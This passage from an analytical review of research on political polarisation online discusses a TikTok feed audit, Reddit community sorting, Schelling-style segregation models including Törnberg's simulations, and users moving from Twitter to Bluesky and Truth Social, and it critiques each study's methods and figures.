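Ibrahim and colleagues tested the audience explanation with TikTok's public data. They simulated feeds that recommended videos in proportion to likes, comments, shares, views or followers, and none produced a skew as large as the real one. Many of the simulations leaned Democratic. The combination of measures that most favoured Republicans would have needed a gap 9.4 times as large to explain the result. But TikTok does not publish how long people watch each video, which may be the most important signal. If Democrats stop to watch attacks on their own party, and the algorithm responds to that watch time, the feed would show them more of these videos.

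The evidence on supply is mixed. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the research team's account of the project, acknowledges that the supply of partisan content is asymmetrical and that the experiment inherited some of the imbalance. In the audit's statistical model, the likelihood that a recommended video was an attack depended on its author's reach and its number of comments, not on the account's conditioning. McSweeney (2026), in *TikToking To Voters?*, analysed 680 videos from the two presidential campaigns and found that Trump's consistently drew more engagement than Harris's. This fits an audience or supply explanation, although engagement also depends on how often TikTok recommended the videos.

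The conditioning might have contributed to the skew. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican set leaned towards independent creators. TikTok's software may group a senator's followers with general news viewers and a combative commentator's fans with other partisans. If so, part of the skew would reflect the kinds of channels the researchers chose rather than the party those channels supported.

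A platform rule is the hardest explanation to test from outside. Rules that alter the mix of videos exist. In 2021 TikTok tested a feature meant to prevent long runs of videos from one category, according to 24matins' *Le Sénat américain enquête sur les tests de sécurité de TikTok* (2026). The test covered 15 million American users, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok's safety experiment*, and two senators have demanded an explanation of it. Neither report discusses party politics, but they show that the company can run the sort of experiment that would settle whether a platform rule is responsible.

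*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), an earlier audit by largely the same team, used 360 automated accounts in six groups from far left to far right and found the opposite lean to TikTok's. Video recommenders therefore do not all lean the same way. TikTok's may also have changed since its audit. A group of American companies took control of its US business in January 2026, and the Justice Department says TikTok has since updated its algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

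### Separate feeds and separate communities

The audit accounts followed nobody, posted nothing and never read a comment, so the audits measured exposure, not whether users formed communities. Two left-leaning viewers can get nearly identical feeds for a year without knowing of each other. A segregation index calculated from their viewing would group them together, far from a right-leaning viewer, but a map of ties between users would show all three as isolated. TikTok's software could therefore put each of them in a filter bubble without creating an echo chamber.

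TikTok users can meet in the comments. In a sample of 500 comments on political videos, Ibrahim and colleagues found that 63% of those under Democratic-aligned videos and 52% of those under Republican-aligned ones agreed with the video's side, while opponents wrote 13% and 9%. So commenters mostly met allies or people without an obvious side. If researchers linked everyone who commented on the same video, as Cinelli and colleagues did on Facebook, TikTok would probably look clustered, but here too most of the links would join strangers.

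The audit also did not measure anyone's opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in videos favouring their own party. The sample was 55% Republican and recruited online, and respondents had to recall a year of viewing, so the survey is weak support for the audit and no evidence that opinions changed.

Audits use automated accounts, so real viewing histories could show how far their results apply to people. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 public videos about that autumn's protests, then asked users to donate their watch histories, because public data show what people posted but not what each person saw. These histories come only from volunteers.

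## Communities without personal ranking, 2021 to 2026

TikTok's software can show two people opposite political videos even if neither belongs to any community. For a long time, Reddit users instead chose their communities, and votes set the order of posts for everyone who opened one. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, describe Reddit's approach to personalised recommendation as minimalist throughout the period they studied, which ended in 2018. If Reddit's users still divided by politics in those years, software that predicts each person's tastes was probably not the main cause.

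### Where people comment

Waller and Anderson, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, collected all 5.1 billion comments posted on Reddit between 2005 and 2018. They placed the 10,006 largest communities on a left-right scale without using the text of any comment. A machine-learning method positioned the communities in a 150-dimensional space so that those with similar commenters were close together. Waller and Anderson took the direction from r/democrats to r/Conservative as a first political axis, added the directions between nine similar pairs, such as the question-and-answer forums for Clinton and Trump supporters, and averaged the ten.

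A community's score therefore reflects who comments there rather than its topic. For example, r/LesbianGamers, a forum about games, has a clearly left-leaning score. The scores correlated strongly with the declared politics of partisan communities (0.92), but much less strongly with the 2016 presidential vote in cities that have their own subreddit (0.39).

The most left-wing communities received 8% of all political comments, but people who commented in them made an average of 44% of their political comments there. For the most right-wing communities, the figures were 16% and 62%. If politics had no effect on where people commented, the two figures in each pair would be about equal. Users clearly separated by community, but not completely, since commenters in the left-wing communities made more than half of their political comments elsewhere, on average.

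The separation grew suddenly in 2016. Far-left and far-right communities received 2.8% of political comments in January 2015 and 24.8% in November 2016. Most of this change did not come from long-standing users moving towards the extremes. Before 2016, only 2% to 3% of users moved at least one standard deviation towards either end of the scale over twelve months, and the share was still only 11.3% in November 2016.

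People who made their first political comment in 2016 wrote 38% of that year's political comments. If they had commented in the same kinds of communities as the average user of 2015, the overall rise would have been less than half as large. The whole increase was on the right, where large communities such as r/The_Donald were growing, while activity on the left and in the centre did not change.

Waller and Anderson call this increase polarisation, but they measured where people commented, not their opinions or their feelings about opponents. They also gave each community a single score for all 14 years, which misses any change in a community's membership. Their results are good evidence that people can sort themselves into like-minded groups without a personalised feed, whereas on Facebook the company's suggestions had led many people into groups. The results are weaker evidence that Reddit's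 structure caused the sorting, because the surge coincided with an election campaign. The subreddits gave newcomers somewhere to gather, but the newcomers may have arrived with settled political views.

### Replies across party lines

De Francisci Morales and colleagues studied the same election in r/politics, a forum shared by both sides, and found that users preferred to interact with opponents. They labelled Reddit users who had posted in the subreddits for Trump or Clinton as supporters of that candidate. They collected these users' replies to one another in r/politics during 2016. The data included 27,012 Trump supporters, 4,206 Clinton supporters and 716,765 replies.

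Trump supporters received about 66% of these replies. If politics had not affected whom people replied to, each side would have sent about 66% of its replies to Trump supporters.

| Replies written by | Sent to Trump supporters | Sent to Clinton supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 62% | 38% |
| Clinton supporters | 72% | 28% |
| Either side, if politics made no difference | 66% | 34% |

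Both sides replied to opponents somewhat more often than chance would predict. About half of all replies crossed party lines, compared with an expected 45%. Trump supporters still sent most of their replies to one another because there were so many of them.

Clinton and Trump supporters both replied more negatively to opponents than to their own side. On a scale of emotional tone from −1 to +1, Clinton supporters' replies averaged 0.058 to each other and 0.011 to Trump supporters. This supports the suspicion that a reply network looks mixed partly because people argue.

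Monti, Starnini and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Demographic rather than Ideological Segregation in News Discussion on Reddit*, found that in every year from 2016 to 2020, left-leaning and right-leaning users on r/news replied to each other more than chance would predict. But users tended to avoid replying to people of a different age or income, even though Reddit doesn't display either. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for different groups' interest in different news topics. They estimated each user's politics, age and income from the other subreddits where the user posted, using Waller and Anderson's scores.

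In *Non-Polar Opposites*, Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues (2022) studied 421 million comments from across Reddit, posted by nearly six million users over 13 years. They found both echo chambers and hostile contact between communities, but neither held everywhere. Toxic language was more common between communities on the same political side than between opposing ones, particularly on the left, though they think this is mainly because communities join in attacking a shared opponent.

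### How the sample decides the answer

These findings are compatible because one person can use several communities. The commenters Waller and Anderson studied used an average of 9.6 subreddits each. Suppose 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning users each write ten comments a month, eight in a forum for their own side and two in a shared forum. Each comment replies to a randomly chosen member of the same forum.

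| Communities in the sample | Replies that cross the political divide |
|---|---|
| The left's forum only | 0% |
| The shared forum only | 50% |
| All three forums | 10% |

A researcher who sampled the left's forum would find users of only one political leaning, and one who sampled the shared forum would find the two sides mixing freely, even though users behave the same way in both cases. Only the third sample shows that most conversation stays on one side.

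Something similar happened on Reddit in 2016. r/The_Donald admitted only Trump supporters, and its rules provided for removing dissenters. Only 2.9% of the users De Francisci Morales and colleagues identified had posted in the home communities of both candidates. The researchers chose r/politics because they needed a large political forum that both sides visited regularly, but they warn that the users they studied do not represent r/politics as a whole.

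Neither kind of study explains how the partisan forums became partisan. Some, like r/The_Donald, were founded for one side. Others may start out mixed and then lose their political minority. The best-known explanation of how that could happen comes from research on housing.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how much racial segregation could result from individual choices alone. He began with 70 stars and zeros in random order along a line, and counted each as dissatisfied unless at least four of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind. At the start, 26 were dissatisfied. Each dissatisfied member moved in turn to the nearest place that met the requirement, and after two rounds none were dissatisfied.

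By then the line had formed six solid blocks, and 81.5% of the average member's neighbours were of the same kind, though nobody had asked for more than half. Alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, but individual moves did not lead to that arrangement. Each move changed the surroundings of people at both the old and new positions, so some who had been content then wanted to move.

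Schelling also tried this on a board with 208 squares, about 30% of them empty. When members wanted at least half of their neighbours to be like them, they ended up with four or more like neighbours for each opposite one. When they wanted only about a third, the ratio stayed below 1.5 to one. Segregation went from slight to striking as the demand rose from about 35% to 50%.

In a second model, Schelling replaced the board with a bounded neighbourhood, where everyone cares about the same overall mix. This is much closer to a subreddit than the board is. If people of either colour leave once their colour's share falls below 25%, any mixture between 25% and 75% survives, while a more lopsided mixture loses its minority. If the leavers move to places where they form the majority, they may push out the minority there.

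Researchers have since varied the rules of the Schelling model many times, and the results depend on the rules chosen. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025) compared 54 versions in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*. Where segregation appeared, it typically began when members required between 0.35 and 0.5 of their neighbours to be like them. Ten versions never segregated, and another ten did so only at some search distances. Segregation began at about 0.35 when dissatisfied members moved to random places across the whole board, compared with 0.45 when they moved to the nearest suitable place. Long moves disturb neighbourhoods everywhere rather than only nearby.

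### Leaving when almost nobody agrees

Törnberg (2025) adapted Schelling's idea to online groups in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*. The numbers below come from the revised version, published in *PLOS ONE* as *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026).

The simulation has 2,000 users, or agents, spread at random over 20 communities. Each agent has one of two opinions and never changes it. On its turn, an agent meets ten members of its community, chosen at random rather than by a feed algorithm, and counts how many share its opinion. If the fraction who do is no higher than a threshold θ, the agent moves to another community picked at random, without knowing who is there. A run lasts 50 rounds, and each agent gets about one turn per round.

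In an evenly split community, each of the ten people an agent meets has a one in two chance of agreeing with it. The chance that none agrees is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or 0.00098. There are ten ways for exactly one to agree, so the chance that at most one agrees is 11/1024, or 0.0107. The share who agree can only be a multiple of 0.1, so raising θ from just below 0.1 to 0.1 changes the rule from "leave if nobody agrees" to "leave if at most one person agrees". Among 2,000 agents in balanced communities, this raises expected departures elevenfold, from about two per round to about 21.

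The departures matter because an agent's chance of leaving rises steeply as its side shrinks.

| Own side's share of the community | Chance of meeting no ally | Chance of meeting at most one ally |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 37.6% |

If chance tilts a community of 100 to 60 against 40, and agents leave when they meet at most one ally, about two of the 40 minority members will leave in the next round and probably none of the majority. Newcomers arrive from both sides in roughly equal numbers, so the majority's share grows and the remaining minority members become more likely to leave. Other communities tilt the other way. Törnberg found strong division at a threshold of about 0.12 and complete division within a few rounds at 0.2. Varying the number of agents from 1,000 to 8,000 or the number of communities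 from 10 to 80 barely changed the results.

### Is there really a tipping point at one in ten?

Törnberg contrasts this threshold of about 0.1 with roughly 0.3 in Schelling's model and concludes that online groups segregate more easily than neighbourhoods do. However, the threshold depends heavily on two choices in the set-up.

One is the length of the run. Let p(x) be the chance that an agent leaves when a share x of its community agrees with it. While the imbalance in a community is small, it grows each round by a fraction of about

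g = ½|p′(½)| − p(½)

where p′ is the slope of p. The slope term reflects the extra departures from the shrinking side, and the second term the leavers who scatter evenly over all communities. For the stricter rule, under which agents leave only if nobody agrees, g = 10/1024 − 1/1024 = 9/1024, or 0.9% a round. For the rule that also lets them leave after meeting a single ally, g = 90/1024 − 11/1024 = 79/1024, or 7.7%.

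Imbalances therefore grow under both rules, but they double about every 79 rounds under the stricter rule and every nine rounds under the other. A 50-round run is long enough to show the faster growth but not much of the slower growth. Törnberg notes that the model does not necessarily settle in that time. With several hundred rounds, communities would probably divide even if agents left only when they met nobody who agreed with them.

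The other choice is how many people an agent meets. If agents met 20 members and still left when at most a tenth agreed, the chance of leaving an evenly split community would be 0.0002, about a fiftieth of the chance with ten meetings. The low threshold thus depends on people judging a community by a few encounters. This is plausible for a casual visitor who reads one thread, but less so for a regular who has read hundreds.

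### Why personal ranking can keep a group mixed

Törnberg extended the model with a simple form of personal ranking. A fraction b of the people an agent meets are chosen because they agree with that agent, and the rest are chosen at random, as before. This changes whom each agent meets but not who belongs to the community.

If b is 0.1, one of the ten is certain to be an ally. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 then leaves only if the other nine all disagree. In an evenly split community, the probability of that is 1/512, or 0.002, less than a fifth of the earlier figure. If b is 0.2, the agent always meets at least two allies and never leaves, so the communities stay as mixed as they were at the start.

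Agents also meet more opponents with ranking. With b at 0.2 in an evenly split community, two of the ten agents that an agent meets are guaranteed allies and about four of the other eight agree by chance, which leaves about four opponents. Without ranking, agents sort themselves into like-minded communities and end up meeting hardly any opponents. In Törnberg's simulations, both the real division between communities and the uniformity that agents experienced fell sharply as b increased.

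That second benefit is limited. At b = 0.8, nine out of ten encounters in a perfectly mixed community would be between allies, so each side would see little of the other despite the group's diverse membership.

The result follows almost directly from the model's rule that agents leave when they meet too few allies, because ranking shows them more allies. It would hold on a real platform only if users leave for the same reason and the ranking favours people who agree with them, and neither is certain. On X in 2023, the ranked feed showed Democrats more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, so ranking of that kind could drive a minority out sooner. Törnberg's policy warning, based on the model, is that showing people more opposing views could make mixed communities less stable. None of the experiments described so far tested this in a real community.

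### Why follow networks should behave differently

In the 2025 version, Törnberg argued that such a cascade is unlikely on networks such as X, Bluesky or Facebook. Leaving a group changes the mix for everyone who stays and for everyone in the group the person joins, while unfollowing an account changes only the user's own feed, and the other person's if the tie is mutual. Nobody else becomes more dissatisfied, so one departure doesn't trigger the next. Users of a follow network could still cluster because they prefer like-minded accounts, but their surroundings would be unlikely to become more uniform than they wanted.

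The reasoning is sound for a feed that contains only original posts from followed accounts, but reposts weaken it a little. If Anna unfollows a conservative writer, she stops reposting him, and her followers may see fewer conservative posts even if they change nothing themselves. This effect is probably weaker than that of a group losing members, because most followers have many other accounts in their feeds.

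The evidence offered for the argument is poor. Törnberg wrote that the argument fits studies showing more diverse interaction on networked platforms such as Twitter than on group-based ones such as Reddit, and cited Facebook's 2015 count and the 2021 comparison of four platforms. Facebook's count did not cover Reddit, and the 2021 comparison found opposing clusters on Twitter but not on Reddit, which is if anything closer to the reverse. The 2026 version no longer contrasts the two kinds of platform in this way, but keeps the claim that networks would stay relatively mixed under conditions in which groups divide.

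### How much preference the model contains

The title of the 2025 version referred to division without "homophily preferences", but an agent that leaves because nine out of ten people disagree with it does have such a preference. The text of that version describes the decision to move as governed by a weak homophily preference. The 2026 title more accurately replaces that phrase with "a preference for homogeneity", since the agents would be content with 80% opponents and never seek out a uniform group.

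In Törnberg's model, an agent surrounded entirely by allies never leaves, so uniform communities are stable while mixed ones aren't. Schelling experimented with members who wanted neither too few nor too many neighbours of their own kind. They moved far more often before settling, and more of them may have been impossible to satisfy, so a taste for variety does not produce a tidy mixture by itself. But it removes the one-way shift towards uniform communities on which Törnberg's result depends.

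Another simplification is that agents move to a random community when they leave one. Törnberg reasons that real users tend to choose congenial groups, which would make division stronger than in the model. That is likely, but other differences between the model and real platforms push toward less division. An agent belongs to one community at a time, whereas Reddit users can join a partisan forum and keep commenting in a shared one. Agents also leave only over politics, and no new agents arrive.

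Ordinary turnover could be enough to keep communities mixed. Suppose that in each round a fraction m of members also leave because they are bored or busy, and newcomers drawn evenly from both sides replace them. The growth of small imbalances then falls from g to about g − m. Under the one-ally rule, imbalances shrink if m is above 7.7%, and mixed communities survive. But a round in the model has no fixed length in days, so this threshold can't be compared directly with turnover in a real subreddit. Newcomers may also not be evenly divided, and on Reddit in 2016 they clearly were not.

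The 2026 text also misdescribes its segregation index. It defines the index as the probability that two people who meet within a community share an opinion, and states that fully mixed communities score 0. But in an evenly split community of 100, each agent shares an opinion with 49 of the 99 others, so the index would be about 0.5. For the index to be 0, everyone would have to meet only people who disagree with them. The 2025 version defined its index as the probability of meeting someone with the opposite opinion, so 0.5 correctly stood for full mixing and 0 for complete division.

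Boke and colleagues deal with the same problem by rescaling the average share of like neighbours, Q, to 2Q − 1. For two equal groups, the result is 0 for full mixing (Q = 0.5) and 1 for complete segregation, and a share of 0.9 becomes 0.8. The slip makes individual values in Törnberg's text hard to interpret, but it does not affect the leaving probabilities or the direction of the results.

### Who leaves a real subreddit

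To check whether the leaving rule is realistic, Törnberg analysed comments in r/MensRights from 2008 to 2015. The subreddit began with fairly varied views on gender and became a centre of the "manosphere", a loose set of online communities hostile to feminism. A language model turned each user's comments for a month into a list of numbers representing their meaning. The average of these lists across all active users was the community's centre for that month, and a user's distance from it measured how unusual their language was. Users counted as leaving if they posted nothing for the next six months.

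Among the quarter of users closest to the centre, 13.5% left, compared with 20.0% of the quarter furthest from it. In a regression controlling for year and length of membership, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 17% higher odds of leaving.

Törnberg stresses that this analysis is descriptive and does not test causation. Unusual language can reflect disagreement, interest in a different topic, or a different writing style. Someone who stops posting may have lost interest in Reddit or may still read without commenting. The data also don't show where users went after leaving, so they provide no evidence for the regrouping in the second half of the model's cascade.

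How much people post could explain part of the pattern, because the regression did not include users' number of comments. A person who writes one comment in a month covers one subject, and will probably be further from the average than a person who writes fifty. People who write little are also more likely to stop commenting.

Rizoiu and colleagues divided r/Brexit's activity from 2015 to 2021 into 27 periods and found that 70.5% of users posted in only one of them. Those who left looked slightly more extreme than those who stayed, but the difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for how much people posted and how many others they interacted with. Being one standard deviation more extreme was associated with 0.98 times the odds of returning, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, while being one standard deviation more active was associated with double the odds.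 About half of the people who had interacted with one of the most prolific users came back, compared with a third of the rest.

The r/Brexit result counts against the idea that strong views drive people out, but it does not test Törnberg's rule directly, because the researchers measured how extreme users' comments were, not whether those users were outnumbered. A moderate supporter of Brexit in a mostly anti-Brexit forum may feel more isolated than a fierce opponent. A closer test would compare how quickly each side left as its share of the forum fell, with posting activity held constant.

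## Users divided between platforms, 2020 to 2026

Someone outnumbered in one subreddit can move to another without leaving Reddit, but some people leave for another platform instead. If most of them come from one political side, the divide shifts from within one platform to between two.

Suppose a site has 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning users, and 50 of the left-leaning users move to a new site that nobody on the right joins. If each site counts as a news outlet, the segregation index before the move is 0. After the move, all the right-leaning users are on a site where two thirds of users lean right. For left-leaning users the average share is one third, because half of them are on the old site and half are on the new one, which has no right-leaning users. The index is the difference between these two averages, 0.33. Researchers who studied either site alone would miss this division.

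### Bans, launches and moves on the right

The earlier moves were mostly on the right and mostly followed moderation decisions by larger platforms. According to Quelle and Bovet's *Bluesky* (2024), Voat, a Reddit-like site that closed in December 2020, grew after Reddit banned thousands of subreddits. Gab's founders wanted to attract the alt-right. In June 2020 Reddit also banned r/The_Donald, which had nearly 800,000 users. The subreddit's supporters could regroup on Patriots.win, part of a network of forums called Scored.

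Parler opened in 2018 as an alternative for right-leaning users who disliked Twitter's rules on hate speech and misinformation. It grew in bursts, fastest when conservative commentators promoted it and their followers joined. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account and many accounts involved in the attack. Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Trump's own network, Truth Social, opened in February 2022.

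In *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024) compared nine platforms during the 2020 election campaign. They call a platform an "echo platform" if nearly all its users think alike and rarely see other opinions. To find such platforms, they scored each user by the news outlets the user linked to, as in the 2021 comparison of four platforms, and computed the variance of the scores. The variance is 0 if all of a platform's users have the same score, and 0.16 if half score −0.4 and half +0.4.

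| Platform, 2020 | Variance of users' leaning scores | Links to sources rated questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.16 | 16% |
| Facebook | 0.16 | 15% |
| Parler | 0.06 | 63% |
| Gab | 0.06 | 65% |
| Scored | 0.04 | 78% |
| Reddit | 0.04 | 3% |

Reddit's users were as uniform as Scored's, but on the left. Much of this comes from how the data were sampled: all the Reddit data came from r/politics, and about 99% of the Scored links came from a single community, TheDonald. The last two rows therefore compare one forum from each side and don't show that Reddit as a whole is an echo platform.

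### Parler and Twitter after the 2020 vote

A platform can be politically uniform and still consist of separate communities. Verdear, Hemm and colleagues (2025) studied posts from late October 2020 to 11 January 2021, when Trump's supporters were spreading claims of voter fraud, in *Identifying and characterizing ideologically homogeneous clusters on Twitter and Parler*. They connected users who retweeted or reposted one another's news links, and scored each user from −2 (left) to +2 (right) based on the outlets those links came from. Twitter users formed one cluster on the left and one on the right, with very few ties between them. On Parler, nearly all users were on the right.

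The researchers then divided each network into communities with the Louvain algorithm. Modularity was 0.71 on Twitter and 0.73 on Parler, so Parler's users were split into groups about as sharply as Twitter's, even though Parler's groups agreed on politics. Parler's users rarely reposted anything from outside their own group.

Verdear and colleagues measured how one-sided each community's news diet was. For each member, they computed the entropy of the labels of the outlets that member retweeted, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the member's retweets with a given label. They scored each community by averaging 1 − H over its members and classed the top fifth as homogeneous. On Twitter, most homogeneous communities had three to seven users. On Parler, communities of roughly 100 to 1,000 users were the most likely to be homogeneous, perhaps because so many members had joined together,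 following the same commentator.

On this score, a member who splits retweets evenly between "right" and "lean right" outlets gets 0, the same as one who splits them between "left" and "right". Anyone with a single retweet gets 1, which could account for many of the tiny homogeneous groups on Twitter. The difference in users' leanings between the two platforms doesn't depend on this score and is much more reliable.

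### From Twitter to Bluesky

The largest move by left-leaning users was to Bluesky, which works much like Twitter. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced it as a research project in 2019, and it later became an independent company. It admitted its first users by invitation in February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and opened to everyone a year later.

Quelle and Bovet identified the days in 2023 when newcomers to Bluesky were most numerous relative to existing users. The top day was 19 September, when news broke that X might charge everyone a fee. Others included 3 July, after X limited how many posts people could read, and 18 October, when X announced a $1 annual fee for new users in two countries. None of these events was about party politics, but later waves were more closely linked to it. *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024, since updated) reports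 that the biggest wave so far followed the US election of November 2024. By June 2026 Bluesky had around 45 million accounts, but only five to ten million people used it in a given month.

*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, a 2025 study of about 207,000 academics, found that those who had posted political opinions on Twitter, on subjects such as artificial intelligence, affirmative action or how Twitter was run, were more likely to join Bluesky early. The analysis is descriptive, and academics on Twitter already leaned left.

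### News links in two elections

*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, published in June 2026 by the team that had compared nine platforms, examines the news people shared during the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The researchers collected election posts from Facebook, Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for both years, and from Bluesky and Truth Social for 2024 only. They kept the links to outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates and counted how many went to outlets in each political category.

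Twitter changed the most. Left outlets' share of its links fell from 16% to 10% and left-centre outlets' share from 48% to 34%, while right-leaning content increased. Reddit stayed on the left. Bluesky's links went overwhelmingly to left and left-centre outlets, with about 21,000 of 305,000 going to the right. Most links on Truth Social went to right and extreme-right outlets.

Twitter's lost links went to the centre as well as the right. Calculated from the supplement's figures for the change in the number of links in each category, the centre's share of Twitter links nearly doubled, while the share going to outlets rated "right" grew by about 70%. The researchers conclude that the changes don't look like convergence on neutrality, except perhaps on Facebook. That conclusion seems too strong for Twitter.

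The samples also differ most on Twitter, where the change is largest. The 2020 Twitter data contain 69.6 million rated links from Twitter's own search tool, and the 2024 data contain 1.5 million from another team's collection. The 2024 data cover May to July according to one part of the study and January to early November according to another. For Facebook, the researchers had to switch tools after Meta closed the one they had been using. Restricting each year's data to a common period barely changed the results, but this cannot correct for differences in how the posts were collected.

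### Twitter in 2020 and Bluesky in 2024

The researchers also compared which web domains received engagement (likes, reposts, comments and similar responses) on each platform. They took the 20 domains with the most engagement on each platform, 79 in all, and calculated the share of engagement that went to each domain. They then compared the platforms' shares using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the platforms have no domain in common.

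Twitter in 2024 had a similarity of only 0.48 with Twitter in 2020. Bluesky in 2024 was the platform most similar to Twitter in 2020, at 0.61.

| Share of engagement | Twitter 2020 | Twitter/X 2024 | Bluesky 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 10.4% | 1.8% | 11.4% |
| Washington Post | 7.3% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| CNN | 5.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Fox News | 4.0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| ActBlue (Democratic fundraising) | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0% |

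Big liberal newspapers had the standing on Bluesky that they had mostly lost on X, which fits the idea that part of Twitter's old audience moved there. The researchers call the two engagement patterns "nearly identical", but a similarity of 0.61 does not justify that. Facebook's similarity to its own pattern four years earlier was 0.66, and Facebook had clearly changed.

They also observe that the combined leaning scores of X's and Bluesky's users in 2024 are distributed roughly as Twitter users' scores were in 2020. They describe this comparison as qualitative. Its result depends on how much weight each platform gets, and the numbers of active users sampled (about 23,400 on X and 4,400 on Bluesky) are a poor guide to the platforms' real sizes.

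### Engagement compared with supply

A platform might carry many links of one kind that hardly any users engage with. To check for this, the researchers divided each category's share of engagement (E) by its share of links (S), so R = E/S. If left outlets supply 40% of the links and receive 60% of the engagement, R is 1.5.

A ratio above 1 can arise by chance because a few outlets receive most of the engagement. Fox News alone drew about half of this engagement on YouTube in 2020, so whichever category contains it will look popular. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the political labels among the outlets 1,000 times, keeping each outlet's links and engagement the same. They counted a ratio as significant only if the shuffles seldom matched it.

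Left outlets received more engagement than their supply of links would predict on Reddit, and right outlets did on Facebook. On YouTube, the right had the advantage in 2020 and the left in 2024, though the researchers had added the channels of 1,480 news outlets to the sample in between. On Bluesky, the few links to right outlets drew significantly less engagement than their number would predict. Centrist outlets did poorly everywhere except on Truth Social, where engagement was nearly proportional to supply. On X in 2024, left and extreme-right outlets both received more engagement than their supply would predict, but only the left's result was significant, which does not quite fit a simple account in which the left moved to other platforms.

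These ratios show that attention was lopsided. The researchers read them as users' preferences, but the ratios cannot separate preferences from the effects of ranking, because people can only respond to posts they see. If a ranked feed shows a post to twice as many users, the post will probably get more likes even if each reader is no more likely to like it. Reddit's measure also subtracts downvotes, so a majority can push the other side's score down.

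### The users who stayed

To test whether Twitter's move to the right came from users changing their minds, the researchers compared the 2020 and 2024 scores of 6,786 people who had posted at least ten times in both elections. Of those on the left in 2020, 96.2% were still on the left in 2024, and 87.4% of those on the right were still on the right.

At these rates, conversion is unlikely to have caused the shift. In a group with 650 left-leaning and 350 right-leaning users, about 25 people would have crossed to the right and 44 to the left, moving the group slightly leftwards. Conversion would have moved a group rightwards only if its left-leaning users outnumbered its right-leaning users by more than 3.3 to one. The shift in Twitter's links probably came from changes in who was posting, how much they posted, or how the researchers collected the data.

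The study's own comparison with chance gives a weaker result. The researchers simulated each user's 2024 score by adding random noise to the 2020 score, scaled to the spread of that user's individual posts. In this simulation, 90.9% of left-leaning and 88.1% of right-leaning users kept their leaning. Real users on the left were more likely to keep theirs than the simulated ones, while those on the right were slightly less likely.

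But an average over many posts varies far less than a single post. In the simulation, a user who averages −0.3, with a spread of 0.3, crosses zero 16% of the time. With the noise of an average over ten independent posts, the user would cross zero about once in 1,300 times. The simulation exaggerates random drift, so some of the real crossings were probably changes of opinion, or at least of reading habits.

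The sample also leaves out anyone who had left Twitter by 2024, the people who matter most for platform sorting, and the researchers did not match accounts across platforms. They write that their data "do not allow strong causal claims" about migration, although the study's title says that sorting "drives" fragmentation.

Inferring people's views from the political labels of the outlets they link to adds some error throughout. In the earlier study of nine platforms, for example, Voat seemed to have a fair number of links to left-leaning outlets. But six forums supplied 89.5% of those links, and most of the six belonged to the alt-right or to conspiracy theorists, who may have posted the links to mock them.

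### Leaving and falling silent

Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used the American National Election Studies, which interviewed representative samples of citizens in 2020 and 2024, including people who don't post. Törnberg weighted Twitter's users by how often they said they posted about politics. By this measure, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in 2020, and Republicans were slightly ahead by 2024, a swing of about 50 points.

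X's user base was close to even in 2024 and still slightly Democratic. Many Democrats kept visiting but posted much less. A study of shared links covers only people who post, so it would miss these Democrats just as if they had moved to Bluesky. Some of the apparent sorting between platforms in the link data is probably Democrats posting less, not leaving X.

The survey also contains signs that users changed platforms. The user base of platforms outside the seven largest went from strongly Republican to leaning Democratic, a change of roughly 20 points by Törnberg's estimate, without growing noticeably. Törnberg infers that Republicans returned from sites like Truth Social to X as Democrats left for Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads. This is plausible, but the survey groups those sites together, and the analysis compares two samples rather than tracking individual users.

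### Which feeds Bluesky offers

Bluesky is a useful contrast because its users can choose the software that orders their posts. In 2026 a new user gets two feeds. "Following" is chronological, and "Discover" is a ranked mix of trending posts, posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from people close to the user in the network. Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* calls Discover the default but says users can remove or replace it. Suder's guide, last updated in August 2026, explains how to make Following the main feed. Bell (2026) reports in *Bluesky has a new setting to help you avoid accidentally going viral* that the company began letting users keep their own posts out of Discover in August 2026.

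Bluesky users can also subscribe to thousands of feeds that other people have made with outside tools. MySky, one of the more elaborate feeds, predicts engagement as X's feed does, and gives equal weight to how constructive a post is. Users can change both weights. The feed had over 60,000 daily users in September 2026, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. That is around 1% of the people who use Bluesky in a month.

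Uptake of optional feeds was low earlier too. Quelle and Bovet counted 39,639 of them by May 2024, but only 139,000 of five million users had ever liked one. Likes are only a rough measure of use. Most people probably read the feed the app opens on, as they do on X.

### A one-sided network

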